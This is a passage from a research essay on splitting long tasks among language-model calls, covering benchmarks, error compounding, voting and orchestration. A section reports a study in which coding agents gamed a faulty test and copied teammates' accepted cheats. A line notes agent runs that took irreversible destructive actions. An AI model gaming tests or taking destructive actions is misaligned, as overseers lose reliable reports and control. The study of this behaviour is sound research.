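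Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on older benchmarks. The RLM raised its score on OOLONG from 64% to 78% and left it at 62% on LongBench-v2. OOLONG can be split into independent judgments about single entries, so each sub-call has all the information it needs. The support log has the same structure, so the gain on OOLONG is a good reason to expect that splitting would still help a newer model count failed payments.

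Weaker models gained more from the added software. Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 0% with direct calls to 38.5% with its best system, and GLM-5.3's rose from 9.5% to 42.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only eight points. These best results all came from coding agents that keep the input in files, not from RLMs.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) also supports the result on OOLONG. It replaces plain sub-calls with complete agents that each have their own files and tools. Using GPT-5 on inputs of up to four million tokens, this system scored 81.36%, compared with 71.75% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex can already use code to work with files, so this comparison comes closer to measuring what the extra agents add, though they also use more computation.

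*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model trained to divide documents among agents. On OOLONG, the model did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it above 40,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4's accuracy began to fall. On another test, finding the most common words in a text, the small model lost accuracy as the documents grew longer. Its method of combining the agents' results discarded information, so premise 5 failed even though each agent had a short document.

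*LCM* (2026) describes a system in which software runs the loop instead of the model. The model names a file and writes one prompt, and the software applies that prompt to every item in the file. With Claude Opus 4.6, this system beat Claude Code on OOLONG inputs from 32,000 to a million tokens. Both systems could pass small jobs to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result supports a more reliable way of running the split, not splitting itself. The comparison comes from the company that built the system.

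### ARC-AGI-3 and the adapted setup

The software around a model also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*Results*). That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

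The adaptation did not split the games among sub-calls. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its previous work. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for the previous model, with a best score of 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

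OpenAI had investigated the cause in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

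Here, calls that started without the earlier reasoning did worse, which is almost the opposite of what the argument for context isolation would lead us to expect. In a game, unlike in the support log, the model needs discoveries from its reasoning about one part to work on the next.

Keeping a long history out of the context can still work if the model can look things up in that history. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a log of the game that it can examine with code. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in this setup, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This divides up the work, but into programs rather than model calls.

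The adapted setup may also have helped by making the inputs more familiar. OpenAI trains its models on conversations that keep the model's earlier reasoning and are summarized when they grow too long, so a history without that reasoning is an unusual input for them. The test can't separate this effect from the benefit of the information itself, because the adapted setup restores both the information and the familiar format.

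## Can a model find the right split?

When the model chooses how to split the task in the root call, that choice may be as unfamiliar to the model as solving the whole task in a direct call. Splitting would then only move the problem to the root call. Premise 4 rules this out by assumption.

The premise is most plausible when a task is unfamiliar only because it is long. In the support log example, the root call reads much the same input whether the log has fifty thousand tokens or fifty million. The premise is less plausible when a task needs a kind of plan the model has never written.

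### Searching a million tokens

The essay by Zhang, Li and Khattab uses a retrieval test, MRCRv2, to study the effect of input length. The test consists of long artificial conversations in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Some of the requests are identical. There may be, for example, eight requests for a poem about penguins, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the fifth. A model with four billion parameters, run as an RLM, scored close to 0% on million-token inputs with eight such targets. After reinforcement learning on 32,000-token inputs with one target, it scored 100% on the million-token inputs.

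The root model had learned a method that worked on inputs about thirty times longer than those in training, but the method may have been plain text search. A few lines of Python can find every request for a poem about penguins and return the text that follows the fifth. The same code works on inputs of any length, and no sub-call has to read anything.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a larger model on MRCRv2 inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two targets, then tested it on inputs of two to four million tokens with eight targets. A version that could write code but not make sub-calls also generalised well. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to choose a program that works at any length, but weak evidence that it can learn to divide a task among model calls, because MRCRv2 doesn't require such division.

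Even here, the model may have needed help from people. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave the root call a page of advice because the models were unfamiliar with the RLM design. The advice was to plan the split before acting, to give each sub-call up to about 100,000 characters, and to avoid sending hundreds of tiny prompts. When they repeated the training without this page on six tasks, the results were similar on five. On the sixth, MRCRv2, the model learned a method that ran into context window limits on long inputs. They used a single random seed, so this could be chance.

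There is a plausible reason it might happen, though. According to *RLM Code*, by shashikant86, an earlier post by Zhang and Khattab described a shortcut where the root call hands the entire problem to one sub-call. This works on short inputs but fails once the input no longer fits in one call. Training on short tasks rewards the shortcut as much as a real split, just as the planted cues in the arithmetic experiments were right on every training problem.

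### Using a learned split on another task

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also tested whether a split learned on one subject works on another. They used three pairs of tasks, choosing pairs in which both tasks need the same kind of split so that the root call could reuse what it had learned. For one pair, they trained models to search 300 documents for passages with a similar writing style and tested them on finding analogous mathematics problems. For another, they trained models to sort and count general questions and tested them on sorting and counting possible spam. The RLM did better on the new subject than the other systems in all three pairs.

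To check for such reuse, they compared what the root model wrote on new tasks with what it had written in training. Their measure, weighted Jaccard similarity, is

Σ min(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*) / Σ max(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*),

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the numbers of times that item *i* occurs in the two texts. If one text contains two items 3 times and 1 time, and the other contains each of them twice, the similarity is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Systems that kept the input out of the context usually wrote something on the new task that closely resembled a successful training run.

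But a familiar plan can still be a bad one. Pi, a coding agent in the same tests, had learned on short OOLONG inputs to have its sub-agents read a fixed part of the data. On long inputs it wrote similar commands, which missed most of the entries. So for premise 4 to hold, the root call must recognise the task, and the plan the model associates with that task must also be correct for it.

Changing one word in the question can make the usual plan wrong. If the manager asks how many different *customers* reported a failed payment, instead of how many *entries* did, adding up the forty sub-counts would count a customer twice if their entries fall in two pieces. In *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, Hurley (2026) built similar pairs of tasks about emails, where one task asks for the number of emails with some property and the other asks for the number of different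 senders. Hurley compared a model with a version trained to work as an RLM, expecting the trained version to add up the sub-counts even where this is wrong.

The trained model didn't double-count senders more often than the untrained one. On 13 pairs of tasks, each model did so twice with one random seed and once with another. Relative to accuracy on emails, the trained model's accuracy on senders was lower than the untrained model's by 8 points with the first seed and 46 with the second. Most of the 46-point difference came from the trained model's improvement on emails. These results are weak evidence because there were so few tasks, and Hurley did not measure whether the root model treated the two questions as the same kind of task.

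Learned splits help much less on tasks with a different structure. The average gains on the eight harder benchmarks were small, and even these overstate the benefit. About 70% of the stronger model's total gain came from OOLONG-Real, which is related to one of the training tasks, and the stronger model's score fell on three of the other seven benchmarks. Training reduced the weaker model's use of sub-calls from 50% of runs to 36%. After training, its average as an RLM was 22.3, about the same as the 22.6 it scored with direct calls.

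### GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini

LongCoT is a 2026 benchmark whose problems consist of many connected sub-problems. Models can solve the sub-problems separately but usually fail on the whole problem. Frontier models scored below 10% when the benchmark came out. LongCoT-mini has 500 easier problems with the same structure. In the benchmark's paper, RLMs mostly did worse than the same models used alone, and the paper concludes that a model needs training to split problems of this kind.

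Zhang and Khattab doubted this, since code can describe a network of dependencies as easily as a list of slices. They ran GPT-5.2, the best model in the original tests, as an RLM without special training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 as an RLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 |
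| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 |

The RLM raised the total score but lost most of the model's ability in mathematics and computer science. The large gains were in logic and chess, where the model can write a solver to do the search. An earlier run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, by the developer Raymond Weitekamp, showed the same pattern, scoring 96.2% in logic and 85.0% in chess, but 6.3% in mathematics and 4.0% in computer science.

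Zhang and Khattab found that most of the failed runs had timed out because the root model tried to solve a mathematics or computer science sub-problem by brute force, which crashed the coding environment. In other runs it divided the problem among sub-calls but rarely checked their answers. So the model could sometimes identify a suitable split and still choose a worse approach. For these two subjects, premise 4 was false for GPT-5.2 in their initial setup.

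Claude Code then read the runs overnight and wrote tips for the root model. The tips explain how LongCoT problems are built, work through an invented example and warn against brute force. GPT-5.2 received the same tips for every problem, and its total rose to 65.6%. With partial credit for problems that require several answers, the total was well above 70%.

Zhang and Khattab present this as an example of their hypothesis. This is a fair reading of the increase from 50.6% to 65.6%, which required no change to the model. The increase is much weaker evidence for premise 4. Claude Code wrote the tips after reading failures on the same benchmark that Zhang and Khattab then used to measure the improvement. The tips also describe the structure of the problems and give an example of how to divide one, which is much of what the root call was supposed to work out. The 65.6% therefore measures how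 well GPT-5.2 carries out a split after another system has studied the task. Testing the tips on the rest of LongCoT would show whether they work beyond these 500 problems, but GPT-5.2 would still not have found the split on its own.

A much simpler rule would also have recovered most of the improvement. If GPT-5.2 had worked alone on mathematics and computer science and as an RLM on everything else, it would have scored about 60%. This rule also relies on hindsight, but its score suggests that much of the loss came from using the RLM where a direct call was better.

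The tips might have helped simply by explaining the problems, in which case they should also help GPT-5.2 without the RLM. As a control, Zhang and Khattab asked for similar tips for GPT-5.2 alone, and revised them more often than the RLM's tips. The model generally did worse with them than with the ordinary prompt. Their explanation is that a model can have the right split and still be unable to keep track of it in one chain of thought. They don't give scores for the control, and the RLM had a coding environment that the plain model lacked. A run with the tips and the coding environment but no sub-calls would show whether the coding environment or the sub-calls made the difference.

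### Splitting and solving as separate skills

Low scores on LongCoT-mini can come from bad splits or from sub-calls that fail. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied splitting and answering separately by having one model write up to three sub-questions and another answer them and then the original question. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and the much smaller Vicuna-13B, which they also trained to imitate GPT-3.5's sub-questions or its solutions. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two simpler ones.

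| Splits the question | Answers it | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The small model learned to split about as well as its teacher, but it was still much worse at solving. Wu and colleagues think this is because solving requires a lot of knowledge, while splitting mostly requires understanding the question. For example, splitting "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" doesn't require knowing either player's age.

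The skill also seemed to carry over between subjects. One example question, about a football report, was how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. A Vicuna model trained to split only GSM8K's math problems produced the same split as one trained on DROP, with a subquestion for each team's number. This is more encouraging than the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that examples of splitting from one domain rarely helped in another.

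These results support premise 4 for questions whose wording nearly states the split. They don't show that a model can find a split it hasn't been shown, because Vicuna learned from a model that could already split questions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the skill is easy to copy but hard to acquire in the first place, and compare this to the difference between learning a theorem in class and discovering it.

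Several groups in 2026 trained a model to split tasks and delegate the pieces. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only this model and leaves the ones that do the work unchanged, so any improvement has to come from better splitting and delegation. The training rewards good results, low cost and plans that are complete enough to run. A plan can be complete enough to run and still be wrong, so the model has to learn correct splits mainly from the reward for results. In *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), the trained model also decides whether to split the task at all and which model gets each piece. The main agent in *AOrchestra* (2026) can also act directly or delegate. By the break-even calculation, the option to act directly matters most when a direct call would usually succeed.

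Training only the manager is also limited, because the models that do the work stay the same, and better delegation can't produce a skill that none of them has. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes this point about Puppeteer, the earliest such system it covers.

### Fixed code, borrowed plans and written hints

If choosing a split is too hard for a model, people can give it a short list of options. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for long inputs. In the root call, the model sees the input's length and first 500 characters and picks one of six task types, such as search, classification or comparison of pairs, without writing any code. Fixed code does the rest. For a counting task, it cuts the input repeatedly until each piece is short enough, sends the pieces to the model and merges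 the results.

Roy and colleagues compared this with an ordinary RLM on four tasks, using nine open models. The fixed code won 29 of the 36 comparisons, including all 12 with the weakest models and 11 of 12 with the medium ones. With the strongest models, each method won six. The fixed code raised the average score from 13.8 to 35.7 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 55.3 to 57.9 for Llama-3.1-405B. Four of the ordinary RLM's seven wins were on CodeQA, where strong models used methods that were not on the menu, splitting a collection of program files by file or by function, or rereading parts.

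To find out what made the difference, they changed one part of the system at a time, using Qwen3-8B on OOLONG. The complete system scored 48.3. The score fell to 24.1 when the model wrote its own code, 31.5 when the number of pieces was random, and 41.2 when the code treated every task as classification. So Qwen3-8B could answer questions about the pieces fairly well, but its score halved when it had to organise the work. We would expect this if premise 1 holds for a model and premise 4 does not.

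These results seem inconsistent with the algorithm that Roy and colleagues describe, which sends an input straight to the model if it fits in the context window. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and the OOLONG inputs were at most about that long, so for these models the system should have scored nearly the same as a direct call. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.7 with the system and 14.3 with a direct call. The experiments presumably used a different rule for when to split, and until that rule is clear, the sizes of the gains deserve some caution.

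A menu works only if its designer has anticipated the kind of task. Another approach is to train the root model to use splits that a stronger model devises for each kind of task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave Claude Opus 5.5 practice data from each of the eight harder benchmarks, along with some runs by the model they wanted to train, Qwen3.8-27B. Opus 5.5 proposed a program for splitting each kind of task and made up new tasks with different content that the same program would solve. They then collected about 8,000 root-model runs that followed these programs and trained Qwen3.8-27B on them, together with some sub-call runs for one benchmark. For three of the benchmarks, the sub-calls in the practice runs were fake and returned prepared correct answers, so the root model could practise splitting tasks without any model having to solve the pieces.

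The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, up from 46.1. It used sub-calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns. A comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B trained by reinforcement learning on the same made-up tasks without seeing the programs, averaged 52.9. Each model did better on four of the eight benchmarks, but RLM-27B's leads were much larger, such as 82.0 against 60.1 on LooGLE, a test with inputs of at least 500,000 tokens. The two models learned by different methods, so not all of the difference is due to the borrowed plans.

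Opus 5.5 designed the practice tasks with the benchmarks in mind, so these scores show that a model can apply a split it has practised to new material. They don't show how it would handle a kind of task that neither it nor Opus 5.5 had prepared for. For a known kind of task, adding the split to the training distribution is a practical way to make premise 4 true.

Describing a good split to the model can lower its success rate. In another test, RLM-27B had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which it could nearly always solve separately, and each correct answer unlocked the next task. Without a hint, it worked through the tasks in one growing history and completed 55.2% of the chains. With a hint to solve one task and then pass the remaining ones to a new RLM with an empty context, it completed only 47.2%. Similarly, a summary of the paper *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that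 agents given only the first few steps of a detailed workflow sometimes succeeded more often than agents given all of it.

After training on examples of the hinted plan, RLM-27B completed 77.5% of the chains. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which was much less reliable on the separate tasks, fell from 19.3% to 9.9% with the same training.

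## What happens when one call's output feeds the next?

In the support-log program, none of the forty sub-calls receives another's answer, so a mistake in one changes the total but can't affect the other calls. Many tasks don't divide this way. An agent that repairs code edits a file, reads the test results and edits again, so each call's input includes text that earlier calls produced. The induced distribution then depends on the model's own outputs, and later inputs can become unfamiliar even if the first ones were familiar.

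### How one mistake can spoil many steps

This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, such as a driver. The training data cover only the situations the expert gets into. If the learner steers a little too far to the right, it reaches a part of the road where the expert never drove and has no examples of how to get back.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had already proved. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step's cost is at most 1, then the learner's expected cost over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

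*T* is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil every step after it. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, a run would average 0.1 mistakes if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but the bound allows an average of up to 10.

Ross and colleagues cite an example in which growth of this order occurs. Its formula describes a system that copies a yes-or-no value from each step to the next and flips the value by mistake with probability ε. After a flip, the system keeps copying the wrong value until another flip corrects it. With the same numbers, an average of 4.7 of the 100 steps are wrong.

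The earlier error bound for a program grew only in proportion to the number of calls because it covered just the chance of a first mistake. In this example, the chance of any mistake in 100 steps is at most 10%. Drift after that mistake matters when a partly correct result is still useful, or when the program could otherwise recover.

A second theorem accounts for recovery from mistakes. Suppose one wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The learner's extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where ε here means the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If the expert can always repair the damage at a cost of 3, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, *u* is about as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic in *T* again.

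To lower the error rate in these situations, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. These steps repeat, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. The method requires an expert who can label any situation and a learner that can do well in all of them. For a language model, the equivalent is to train on the inputs the program actually produces, including those that contain mistakes.

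Later theory qualifies these results. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that DAgger's advantage in experiments may have causes other than task length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system. Researchers therefore have to measure how fast errors build up in a language model.

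### Errors that make further errors more likely

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the user sends a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. When tested on look-ups and additions separately, the models were almost perfect. With a running total, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

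One experiment tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones by replacing the model's past replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. A reply counted as right if it correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the measure doesn't count old mistakes that the model only carries forward.

Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost none. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger size did not reduce this effect.

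They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a conversation full of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong total. If so, the harmful context doesn't have to be unfamiliar, because the model may have seen plenty of text with errors and be continuing it with more errors, as such text usually does. Premise 1 would then fail even for an in-distribution input, because the likely continuation is wrong.

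Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, or because the setup deleted their earlier reasoning and they worked out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect. Most frontier models now reason before they answer, so they may be less prone to self-conditioning than the results for other models suggest.

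Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a task was correct.

A wrong value can also make later values wrong without causing any new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each reply. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps when its history was unaltered. Serval then added ten to one number in that history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still off by ten about twenty steps later. Each new number was correct given the one before, as with the copied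 yes-or-no value. When the test program stated the correct last number before every message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Serval also put a block of irrelevant text before each message, which led to numbering errors in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. Adding the correct last number eliminated the errors, while adding neutral text of the same length left errors in 19 runs. Reminding the model only once, after its first error, often failed. The test used one small model and a trivial counter, but the result supports keeping such values in code wherever possible, as the support-log program does with its total.

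### Accuracy over longer chains

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy falls when one call has to carry out more steps in a row. It tested five older models, none specialised for reasoning, on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. It fitted the curve *p*^*N* to the results, where *N* is the number of steps and *p* is the chance of getting a step right if every earlier step was right. The table shows the highest *p* on each task and the number of steps at which the curve falls to 50%.

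| Task | Best model | *p* | Steps at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate and rearrange a 3×3 grid of numbers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 9.6 |
| Update seven variables that hold digits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.987 | 53 |
| Track alliances and rivalries among ten parties | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.863 | 4.7 |

The curve fits Claude's results on the seven variables well. It predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and Claude scored 55%. On the alliances, it predicts 48% at five steps and 23% at ten, but Claude scored only 35% and 5%. A new alliance can change many other relationships, so a single step may require a lot of updates. Telling Claude to restate all the relationships after every step did not help, as it failed all 20 of the 15-step problems with and without this instruction.

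What happens after the first error can't change the chance of an error-free run, because *p* applies only while everything so far is right. So the curve isn't optimistic for the reason Chapra and colleagues give, which is that an error makes later errors more likely. It is too optimistic if *p* itself falls as the text grows longer or the steps get harder. Self-conditioning affects only runs that already contain an error, so a good fit is no evidence against it.

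The scores also include some luck. In 14.5% of the correct answers across the benchmark, at least one intermediate step was wrong.

Newer models still do worse on longer chains. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates events in 3D scenes, scores on one task fell to about a fifth of their short-chain level at 13 steps for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it ran in Codex. Longer chains may be harder for other reasons too, so these results don't show how much of the decline comes from earlier mistakes.

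### Hiding, checking and undoing mistakes

Context isolation can prevent self-conditioning by hiding past mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and shorter windows worked better. This works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest total from earlier turns. But isolation can't repair a wrong total. The next call starts from that total and has even less information to detect the mistake.

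A program can also check each output before passing it on. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models using chain of thought did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. A check helps only if it catches more errors than it introduces, which may not happen when a model repeats its own calculation.

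Checks that don't rely on the model's judgment seem to work better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that coding agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because their environment gives detailed feedback. Agents that operate ordinary computer applications get less feedback and tend to stay stuck even when they notice something is wrong. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and fixing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. *ReflectPO* trains agents to recover using examples from their own runs. Like DAgger, this trains the system on situations it actually reaches.

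The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent go back to a saved state and try another route, which raised success rates on long tasks with several models. This makes *u* smaller in the bound from Ross and colleagues. Going back can't undo actions that have lasting effects outside the system, such as sending an email. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that some runs scored as successes included irreversible, destructive actions.

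### Voting on a million moves

Another remedy is to run each step several times and choose the answer by vote, so that random mistakes rarely reach the next call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

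Each call handled one move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the call returned the next move and the resulting position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it.

For every move, the program collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of all others. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. So the right answer wins with probability

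1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Error rate per vote | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | under 0.1% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 97.6% |

With a 1% error rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

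This makes small pieces more attractive than they looked in the break-even calculation. Each decision must still be very reliable, but voting can achieve that with a modest number of extra calls. Voting works much less well for large pieces, because long answers rarely match exactly. With a 1% error rate per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts.

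Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made about one error per thousand moves, and set *k* to 3. The system got all 1,048,575 moves right.

The program also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again, so no later call read the discarded answers. Long answers were a sign of confusion, since those above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The code rejected any position that did not include each of the 20 disks exactly once.

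The errors were not fully independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers. One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for this move, the model read a peg's list from the wrong end and took disk 14, instead of disk 2, to be the top disk.

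Voting can't correct a mistake that is more common than the right answer. If each vote is right 40% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3. This may be why voting helped so little when Sinha and colleagues tried it on running totals. All the votes in a turn came from the same model reading the same history, so they may often have made the same mistake.

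Towers of Hanoi is a favourable case for chaining calls. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt to test execution separately from planning, so no call has to work out how to split the task. The position is short and exact, and together with the previous move it contains everything the next call needs. As long as each answer is correct, the millionth prompt looks much like the first. Each step also has one right answer in a fixed format, so code can count the votes by exact match.

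Few of these conditions hold when agents write a report or design software. Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, so another model call would have to decide whether they agree, and that call can be wrong. A summary passed to the next call may leave out something that matters much later. Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that a short computer program would solve Towers of Hanoi itself without any model.

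They also ran a small test without a fixed split. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break up multiplication problems, and further calls voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. So voting can also improve the choice of split, at least when the model already proposes good splits fairly often.

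### When a check approves the wrong output

A check can spread a mistake by approving it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write special code to get around a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Even so, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone.

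Other agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference from agents working alone comes from the team instructions, which also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With this sentence but no code from teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A later experiment gives a better estimate of the effect of seeing a cheat, because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

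Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Deleting bad outputs, as Meyerson and colleagues did, is probably safer than leaving them in a shared record with a warning label, though Vaid did not test this. Warnings from honest teammates also worked much better before the cheat had been approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled as accepted.

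Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on later work, but isolating the context greatly reduced this effect. Vaid gave agents a second problem with no teammates' code to read. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

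The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

As with self-conditioning, the input that causes the problem may be familiar. Code that a team has accepted is usually a good example to follow, and a model has probably seen a lot of it in training. Voting would not help either, because when 94% of agents make the same wrong choice after reading the same record, a majority vote makes that choice almost certain.

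## When does splitting a task fail to help?

A program can count failed payments piece by piece because a sub-call can judge each log entry without reading the others. Suppose the manager instead asks which customers received contradictory answers about the same refund. One answer might be near the start of the log and the other near the end, and each might look normal by itself. All forty sub-calls could then receive familiar inputs and make no mistakes, but still miss the contradiction because none of them sees both answers.

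### Answers that depend on distant parts of the input

If the two entries are at random positions, there is a 1 in 40 chance that they fall in the same piece. Sub-calls that each read one piece would therefore miss about 97.5% of the contradictions. The program could give every pair of pieces to a sub-call, but this takes 780 calls, which together read 39 million tokens. If the answer depended on three scattered entries, covering every combination of three pieces would take 9,880 calls.

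A method that uses less compute is to have each sub-call list the refund promises in its piece, with the customers' names, and let code group them by customer. This works because the program can specify in advance what to extract.

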